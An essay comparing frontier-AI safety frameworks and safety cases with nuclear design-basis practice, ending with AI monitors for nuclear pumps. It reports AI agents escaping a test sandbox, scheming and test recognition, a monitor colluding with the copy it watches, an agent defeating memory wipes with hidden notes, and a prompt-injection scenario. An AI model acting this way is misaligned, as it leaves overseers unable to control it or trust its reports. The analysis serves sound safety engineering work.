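AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they prepare for and their planned response to each. These frameworks are a general-purpose model's closest equivalent to a design basis, because developers write them before testing and apply them to every new model. A reviewer can check which threats each framework names, how severe those threats are, and what counts as passing.

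### Which dangers make the list

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either sudden or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, three kinds of capability qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

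The five criteria exclude some dangers, as frequency cut-offs do for British reactors, but they exclude different ones. They leave out dangers that nobody can measure yet, even though these may be serious. The "net new" criterion also leaves out a model that only makes an old crime more common. In 2025, OpenAI put long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and deliberate underperformance in a second group, for research only. By the summer of 2026, it was pausing training, partly because its agents had broken out of a test environment. That breakout is at least as relevant to the second group as to the three tracked categories.

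Regulators can add threats that a developer's own framework leaves out. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. The others are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices match the code and a Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework therefore has risk tiers for all four risks.

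Under the EU code, developers write scenarios for each risk, describing how the model could lead to the harm. They then define measurable tiers of risk, usually based on what the model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's present level. They must also add a safety margin to account for the limits of their tests and possible changes. This process is structured like a design basis, but the developer sets most of the numbers.

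| Document | Threats named | Severity | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| EU code of practice | The four risks above, plus others the developer identifies | Significant impact at EU scale, without a figure | The developer's own tiers, with a margin |
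| California's act | Help with weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | The developer's own published thresholds |

An accident that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California's definition but not as severe harm under OpenAI's. Either threshold is defensible. The last column is weaker because no outside body has set a limit comparable to the dose limits that ONR applies to British reactors.

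In 2024, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. Its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy set a looser requirement for once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic would have to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it had reduced them to "acceptable levels", as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Version 3 of the policy, in force since February 2026, relies on regular risk reports.

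Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". An outsider can check a rating like this only against particular routes to harm. The claim that the model is unlikely to copy its own weights out of the company while several monitors watch it is much weaker than the claim that serious misconduct by any customer's copy is unlikely. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on an older model, Claude Opus 4, did list such routes, including deliberately doing safety research badly and poisoning the training data of later models.

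### OpenAI's rules for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea of a safety case to training itself. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

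The guidelines address three threats, roughly in the order they would arise. First, the model might learn to cheat because cheating was rewarded. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to clean up the training tasks, adjust the graders to penalise cheating, and hide the model's written reasoning from automatic graders so that the model does not learn to disguise its thoughts. Developers should also track how often a model recognises a test and set thresholds that block progress.

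Second, the model might break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment where it works. Developers should attack the sandbox using partly trained versions of the model, and record agents' actions in storage that nobody can rewrite. Third, misconduct might begin anyway, so monitors should catch it and stop the run.

A safety case on these lines must also pass adversarial review inside the company. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must reply. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected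 run.

OpenAI's rules handle dissent better than Diablo Canyon did, because a dissenter can object before a training run starts and gets a reply, whereas Peck objected when the reactors were already running. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model, and the rules cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

The monitoring rule has the clearest numbers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

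These are minimum standards for the response, and whether they are strict enough depends on how fast the harm could happen. The monitors should also catch as much *known* misconduct as possible, but that requirement doesn't cover unknown kinds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had already described new failures that appeared during internal use of a long-running model and that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

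thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the guidelines but worried about the "enumeration pattern" in the part on residual risk, presumably meaning the habit of listing dangers, dealing with each, and treating the rest as zero. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That is a good suggestion, and cheap. On the Nimrod, leaks that did not ignite were the warning.

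By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network cut off from outside, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It was testing this containment by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from.

A test in which OpenAI's strongest model attacks the sandbox used for training specifies a threat much as mock attacks on nuclear plants do. The attacker's goals are stated, and the sandbox passes if the attacker fails. But the model in training may become stronger than the models that tested its sandbox, so the sandbox needs to pass with some margin to allow for what the model learns over the next few weeks.

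### RAND's security levels

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of protection against theft, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker each could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
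| SL2 | Professional hacker | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state, in a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Security levels such as SL3 are the closest match in AI to a design basis threat. They are more open than the nuclear version in one respect, because the NRC does not publish the number of attackers a plant must stop. A developer who claims SL3 is claiming that its security should stop an attack by ten skilled people with a million dollars and several months. An outside team can test that claim, and anyone can see that it does not cover attacks by a state.

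Developers have adopted the levels unevenly. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection "generally aligned" with a RAND level for each dangerous capability. Anthropic's 2025 policy described the attackers instead. Its ASL-3 standard was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted the company.

In May 2025, about a week before it first applied that standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the part on insiders to exclude those who already had access to the systems that process the weights. Like the NRC's removal of weapons from its staff's draft, this may have been a realistic limit, but it still reduced the threat that the defences had to withstand. Critics could spot the change because the earlier list was in writing.

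RAND's levels apply only to theft. A model whose weights cannot be stolen can still help a customer attack a power grid, or mistakenly delete that customer's files. "Probably" is also a lenient standard. If it meant a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, and five capable groups each tried once independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

### A shutdown that comes too late

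Naming the attacker does not show how the defences might fail. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that developers' frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He tried systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-hazard industries.

STPA treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what, including people, software and AI agents. Finally, they ask how each command could become unsafe and what could cause that.

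Mylius applied this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak its code. He started from six possible losses and 18 hazards. One of the control loops works like this:

- **Controller:** the developer team that runs the safeguards
- **Command:** shut down the deployment
- **Controlled process:** the AI agent at work
- **Feedback:** reports from the monitors and the human auditor

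STPA has four standard questions about any command.

| Question | Shutdown |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agent leaks code and the team leaves it running |
| What if someone gives it at the wrong moment? | The team shuts the agent down though nothing has leaked |
| What if it comes too early or too late? | The team delays after an attempted leak |
| What if it lasts too long or too short a time? | The agent stays off long after the team has fixed the problem |

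Mylius links the late shutdown to 12 of the 18 hazards. To find its causes, analysts follow the loop round. The monitor might miss the leak, the alert might reach someone who is asleep, the team might argue about whether it is real, or the off switch might not stop jobs that the agent had started elsewhere. Each step takes time, so the loop is safe only if:

- time to notice + time to alert + time to decide + time to stop < time to leak

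In an illustration with invented figures, the company has 10 gigabytes of secret code and the agent can send out 5 megabytes a second, so the whole codebase would leak in 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If the company used OpenAI's two half-hour limits and needed all of both, it would act after an hour. Staff would have met both limits, but all the code would already have leaked.

The company could limit outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, which would lengthen the leak to about two hours and 47 minutes. It could also pause the agent automatically when an alert arrives. Neither measure would protect a password, which takes a fraction of a second to send. For secrets that small, the company needs a network that blocks all outgoing traffic. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access therefore makes more sense for such secrets than a faster alarm.

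STPA can also find failures that testing each part separately would miss. In Mylius's example, software wipes the agent's memory between tasks to prevent the agent from carrying out a long plan. Even if the wipe works perfectly and passes its own test, the agent can leave itself notes in the company's files and read them afterwards.

STPA doesn't have to take much staff time. In a Google pilot that Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that would probably have caused at least four fewer major incidents if corrected early. But STPA doesn't specify the threat. Mylius assumed that someone had already listed the hazards, and the method doesn't include figures for how clever the agent is or how fast it can send data, which the team needs to tell whether an hour is quick or slow.

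### Two criticisms from safety engineers

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who work on safety at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left behind much of the method (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The paper objects that developers tend to call a system safe because they could not find problems with it at deployment. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the fact that it did not crash in testing is only a small part of the case.

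Feakins and colleagues also think it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI system should be assessed against. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Developers giving a model the wrong goal is a recognised hazard, but Feakins and colleagues ask who decides when it becomes a hazardous event, and whether that happens only when the damage reaches billions of dollars or only if the model is also superintelligent and scheming.

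This criticism is sound. A faulty goal that wastes a customer's money today could do far more damage in a model with wider permissions, so a developer who records only catastrophes misses early evidence. Safety engineers would enter the faulty goal in a hazard log, reduce its risk, and name a person who accepts responsibility for any that remains.

Their own remedies are not very exact. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%, and treat the remaining scheming as a risk that a developer may accept. Such a safeguard still lets through roughly one in ten cases, which is about the highest failure rate allowed at SIL 1, the lowest industrial safety level. The reduction was also measured in tests that a model may recognise as tests.

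They also note that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to have infinite severity. They propose handling this with a British rule under which the owner reduces a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no effort is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the rule sets no stopping point until someone puts a finite value on the loss or sets a maximum acceptable probability.

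In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". By this they mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones. They argue that society decided how much risk to accept in nuclear power and defence, but that companies have largely taken over that decision for AI. They are especially worried about military uses, where vague terms could allow systems that would fail the usual standards.

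The table of frameworks supports their point about who sets the pass mark, but it is less clear that new words are the problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that "threat model" in AI means much the same as "hazardous event" in safety engineering. A familiar word such as "level" can also hide a gap. Safety integrity levels specify how reliable a safeguard must be, whereas the capability levels in most AI frameworks describe how dangerous a model is. A developer could therefore assign a model to the right capability level without saying how often its safeguards may fail.

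### Is safety engineering the wrong model?

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, has replied that safety engineering is a poor model for adversarial problems. An attacker or a scheming AI model might wait for an inspector to leave before causing harm, while a mechanical part such as a bearing fails whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

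The reply is right about much of the mathematics. Two monitors, like two separately written programs, are much better than one only if they don't fail together. In the system Mylius analysed, one monitor is another copy of the agent it watches, and it would add nothing if the two colluded. Rates measured when nobody was attacking may be useless once somebody is. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this when they note that engineers have mostly kept safety cases and security cases separate.

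But nuclear plants prepare for a specified attacker, and test themselves with mock attacks, without estimating how often real attacks will happen. Shlegeris's objection therefore applies much more to relying on failure rates than to specifying the threat. AI control researchers already work similarly, with a red team designing attacks that the developer's team has to stop.

Specifying what a system must withstand is harder for AI than for nuclear reactors, for three reasons. First, a reactor's potential attackers do not become much more skilled between inspections, but a developer's next model may be considerably better at hacking than the last. Second, the government takes responsibility for enemies too strong for a plant's guards, and nobody has clearly done so for AI. Third, when the threat is a misaligned model, the potential saboteur is the system the developer is building, unlike with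 a reactor, and that system was trained on much of what people have published about safeguards.

AI developers have one advantage over nuclear plant operators in testing safety. They can attack a sandbox 10,000 times in an afternoon to see what happens, which nobody can do to a working plant.

### Rewriting a clean test record

Suppose a software company wants to let an agent read web pages and edit private code, and its safety case claims that "the agent committed no harmful act in 10,000 test runs". An outsider could plant instructions on a web page telling the agent to send the code away. If one test page in 5,000 happened to contain such instructions, the 10,000 runs included only about two attacks. The agent resisted both, but its failure rate against such attacks could still be as high as 78% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

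The table rewrites the claim for this one threat. It is an illustration, and all the figures are invented.

| Part of the claim | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider plants instructions in a page or file that the agent reads |
| Severity | The attacker knows the defences, uses the best AI model on the market, and spends $100 of computing per attempt |
| Function to preserve | No private code leaves the company's network |
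| Pass mark | Fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds |
| Evidence | 10,000 attacks, each newly devised, without a leak |
| Margin | The 95% upper bound is 3 in 10,000, about a third of the pass mark. A further 300 attacks at $1,000 each also fail |
| Review trigger | A new model, tool or permission, a stronger attacking model on the market, more than 100 serious attempts a year, or any leak |

The pass mark is based on the loss the company can tolerate. The company expects up to 100 serious attempts a year and would accept one leak in ten years, so at most one in 1,000 attempts may succeed. If attempts rise to 500 a year, the same agent with the same test results could leak once every two years and still meet its pass mark, which is why the number of attempts is one of the triggers.

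The main 10,000 attacks would cost $1 million in computing, and the extra 300 another $300,000. Devising only 50 attacks and running each 200 times might save money, but testers would learn a lot about those 50 and much less about new ones. For a new attack invented next month, the effective sample size is 50, and the upper bound is about 6%, sixty times the pass mark.

The extra attacks test whether the agent's resistance drops sharply at higher budgets. If the agent resists every attack at $100 but gives way at $150, the company is at risk because computing gets cheaper, and the $150 attack could soon cost $100. Three hundred failed attacks at $1,000 put the success rate at that budget below 1%. That bound is too weak to meet the pass mark, but it rules out a sudden collapse.

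The original claim covered every harmful act only in the sense that it excluded none. A critic could still call the rewritten claim narrower, since the company would need further tables to cover deleted customer records or a bad payment. Those tables would list different functions to preserve and probably different attackers, and someone would have to justify where the list of tables ends.

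## What must be shown for an AI component inside a nuclear plant?

The design basis of a nuclear plant specifies the earthquakes, floods and pipe breaks that its equipment must survive, so an engineer who installs AI there already has a list of threats, while the developer of a general-purpose AI model has to draw one up. The engineer has to show that the AI component would keep performing its safety function during those events, or that its failure would do no harm.

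### Why test accuracy isn't enough

Suppose a plant fits an AI monitor to an auxiliary feedwater pump. While the pump runs, the monitor reads its vibration and bearing temperature. While the pump stands idle, it reads the condition of the lubricating oil and the motor's insulation. It has learned from old recordings which patterns come before a breakdown, and it classifies 99.5% of 10,000 new recordings correctly. (All the figures for this monitor are invented.)

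That score may mean little even for ordinary days. If only 50 of the recordings came from failing pumps, a program that always answered "healthy" would also score 99.5%.

Accidents are a bigger problem because every recording comes from a cool, dry room on steady ground. In an earthquake, the vibration sensors would pick up the shaking of the building as well as the pump. If a steam pipe burst nearby, the bearing would heat up even if nothing was wrong with it. The test score doesn't show how the monitor would interpret such readings. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, the consultancy Adelard warns that AI is more likely to behave unexpectedly on inputs that are poorly represented in its training data, such as those that arise when other equipment has failed.

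Adelard also explains why engineers can't write a better specification. If they could state the correct output for every possible input, they could probably program the system without AI. In practice, the training data serve as the specification, so a monitor trained without earthquake recordings effectively has no specification for earthquakes. The plant could shake a spare pump on a test platform and add those recordings to the training data. But an AI model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so correct answers at two strengths of shaking don't guarantee a correct answer at a strength between them.

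### The regulators' 2024 paper

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles rather than requirements and sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts.

| | People can check the output first | AI acts with little or no checking |
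|---|---|---|
| Failure hardly affects safety | Most freedom to use AI | More upkeep, because people have less time to step in |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | A robust check of every output | The AI must work, or more robust equipment must limit the harm |

CNSC, ONR and NRC state that no method exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. They also think that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. They mainly suggest putting conventional equipment around the AI to limit what it can do. If every output the equipment lets through is safe, the plant can rely on the equipment instead of the AI.

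Human checking is a weaker protection, because people may stop checking a system that is usually right.

### The British sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work through a proposed use together before anyone asks for permission. ONR and Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the first one, from 2023. The participants examined AI that helps decide where to inspect a plant's structures for defects, and AI that controls or supervises robot arms handling highly radioactive material in a sealed glovebox.

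The participants did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on the AI. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they advised users to assume that the AI fails, by setting its failure probability to 1. For an autonomous glovebox, the key change they identified was a container strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm could exert. This is a bounding argument based on the arm's maximum force.

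Assuming that the component will fail works only if designers assume the worst kind of failure. For example, a pump monitor that reports a healthy pump as failing could lead somebody to stop the pump, whereas a monitor that stops reporting is only a nuisance.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on a second round of sandboxing, which ended in March 2026. One proposal, from Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C, uses AI to look for defects in X-ray images of welds. A radiographer would review every image in which the AI found a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. The AI could meet it by detecting all 29 serious defects in a test, since an AI that detects only 90% of them would have a less than 5% chance of doing so (0.9^29).

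An AI that only just met the target would miss 10 serious defects in 100. If the radiographer rechecked one cleared image in 20, there would be a 60% chance of catching none of the ten missed defects. Human inspectors miss defects too, but a single AI might miss the same kind of defect in every weld. The safety case therefore has to show what else would reveal a bad weld, or why a leak would be tolerable.

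Another proposal uses AI to recognise particular items of radioactive waste. The AI's detection performance is about 80%, while the existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong place. A conventional gamma detector would check the radioactivity of the items the AI identifies. This check could make a mediocre AI useful, though the designers would still have to show what happens to items the AI misses.

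ONR found no fundamental reason these proposals would be incompatible with British regulation, but this is not a formal regulatory position. It concluded that AI can fail less predictably than traditional software. It also noted that without complete requirements, a risk assessment has no clear reference point, so even recognising a failure is hard.

There is little practical experience to draw on. Both sandboxes used mock safety cases. In April 2024, ONR wrote that nobody in Britain's civil nuclear sector had yet used AI to perform a critical safety or security function. Two years later, ONR still described examples of AI in operation as limited, particularly for safety-related functions, so there can be few complete safety cases to copy. The IAEA has published a broad introduction to AI in nuclear power and, as of April 2026, was preparing a document on its safety and security. ONR says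 in a funding proposal that it chairs that work.

### If the monitor only advises

For a monitor that only advises, the plant must first show that the monitor can't interfere with the pump. A one-way data link would let the monitor read the sensors but send nothing to the pump's controls. The plant must then consider what people might do with bad advice.

If the monitor misses a fault, the plant is no worse off than it would be without the monitor, provided that staff keep doing the regular tests. If it raises a false alarm, staff may take a good pump out of service and depend on the others while they look for the fault. The plant's technical specifications already limit how long a pump can be out of service.

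During an accident, a false alarm from the AI monitor could lead an operator under pressure to stop a working pump. The plant could write a procedure that forbids stopping a pump on the monitor's advice alone, or it could blank the monitor's display whenever the emergency signal starts the pumps. Either way, nobody would rely on the monitor's interpretation of an earthquake, so the plant would not need to specify what that interpretation should be.

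This advantage disappears if the plant uses the monitor to justify fewer tests. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine may then unexpectedly shut down more often, causing reactor shutdowns and extra demands on the safety systems, even though the AI has no safety function.

Suppose the pump develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and that only a test reveals it. With monthly tests, a fault stays hidden for half a month on average, so the pump is out of order about 0.4% of the time. With tests every six months, it is out of order 2.5% of the time. To bring that share back to 0.4%, the monitor would have to catch five out of six faults as soon as they appeared.

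Showing this with 95% confidence would require the monitor to catch 17 real faults in a row. At one fault per pump every ten years, a plant with three pumps would wait about 57 years for that many faults. Several plants could pool their records, but only if their pumps and monitors were similar enough.

### If the monitor can trip the pump

Now suppose the monitor can trip the pump, which means stopping it automatically to prevent damage. Engineers often make equipment such as robot arms safe by having it stop when something goes wrong. But stopping a cooling pump during an accident causes the failure operators are trying to avoid, whereas a damaged pump left running may still deliver water for hours.

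The plant would then have to show that the monitor wouldn't wrongly stop the pump in any design-basis event. Engineers would need to specify what the sensors might read during the design earthquake, in hot steam, at low voltage and with one sensor broken. The monitor's hardware would have to survive those conditions too. Every software update could change the monitor's behaviour, so the plant would need to decide how much of the evidence to collect again after each one.

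Fitting the same monitor to several pumps adds the risk of a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables equipment that was meant to fail independently. Suppose two motor-driven pumps each fail independently in 1 accident in 100, so that both fail in 1 accident in 10,000. If the shared software wrongly shuts down both pumps in 1 accident in 100, the plant loses both about a hundred times as often. The plant would still have its turbine-driven pump, unless that pump had the same monitor.

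Nobody can yet support a figure such as 1 in 100 for the AI. Under the 2023 sandbox's advice, the plant would have to assume that the monitor trips both pumps in every accident. The design would then fail unless something outside the AI blocked the trip.

### Limiting the monitor's authority

A simple electrical interlock could block the AI's request to stop a pump if there was an emergency signal or no other pump was available. The interlock has three yes-or-no inputs, counting the AI's request, so there are eight possible combinations, and only one should stop the pump. Engineers could test all eight in an afternoon. By contrast, if the AI monitor reads four sensors, each with 1,000 possible values, it has a trillion possible inputs at any one moment.

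The interlock itself must meet the design basis. It must survive the earthquake and the steam, and block the trip if it loses a signal. If the AI has stopped a pump just before an emergency, the interlock must also release the pump soon enough for the water to arrive within the required number of seconds. These requirements are demanding, but engineers have long experience meeting them with conventional equipment.

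| What the plant must show | Advice only | Trip through an interlock | Unrestricted trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar sensor readings | Operators don't rely on the monitor in an accident | The interlock blocks the trip in an emergency | The monitor responds correctly in every design-basis event |
| A fault in shared software | Staff don't stop several pumps on its advice | The interlock always leaves a pump available | The fault can't stop several pumps at once |
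| Harsh conditions | A damaged monitor can't affect the pump | The interlock still works | The monitor and its sensors still work |
| Software updates | The advice is still good enough for its use | The update can't alter the interlock | The whole case for the AI still holds |

An owner might object that the interlock disables the monitor just when a warning of a failing bearing would be most valuable. The warning could help operators who have another working pump and time to think. But those operators could still ask an engineer to check the readings without giving the AI control of the pump.

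### US rules on plant changes

In the US, section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations sets out when an owner can make a change like this without first getting a licence amendment. The owner needs an amendment if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or if it could cause a malfunction with a different result from any that the plant's safety report has evaluated.

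An advisory monitor with a one-way link would probably pass, as long as the plant didn't change its tests or emergency procedures to rely on it. An unrestricted trip probably wouldn't pass. If the safety report never considered losing both motor-driven pumps to one software fault, the AI would create a new result. The owner would also struggle to show that any increase in likelihood was minimal, since nobody can quantify how often the AI fails.

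NRC guidance from 2018 lets owners make a qualitative argument for some digital equipment, based on its design features, the quality of its development and its operating history. AI is weak on all three because its internal workings are hard to inspect, Adelard finds it difficult to say what good development practice would be, and AI has little history in nuclear plants.

The NRC has a separate policy on common-cause failure in digital protection systems. Designers have to assess what would happen if a fault in shared software disabled every copy at once, and may need to provide a different way of doing the same job. This could be a conventional interlock, but not a second copy of the AI monitor. CNSC, ONR and NRC also warn of common-cause failures in AI systems that several reactor facilities share.

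These rules predate the current interest in AI. In September 2024, the NRC held a workshop on how its existing framework applies, partly to prepare for reviewing future AI applications, according to its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

### Giving the AI more authority later

ONR suggests that operators start with strict controls and relax some as they learn how the AI performs. This is sensible for the conditions they have observed. If the monitor runs for five years and its warnings usually prove right, the plant could reasonably let it schedule inspections.

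The same five years wouldn't justify removing the emergency interlock. They would probably include no design-basis event, and the interlock would have blocked any wrong trip in an emergency. To argue for removing it, the owner would need evidence from accident conditions, such as tests on a shaking pump in hot steam, and a way to show that the AI would also behave properly in conditions that fall between the ones tested.
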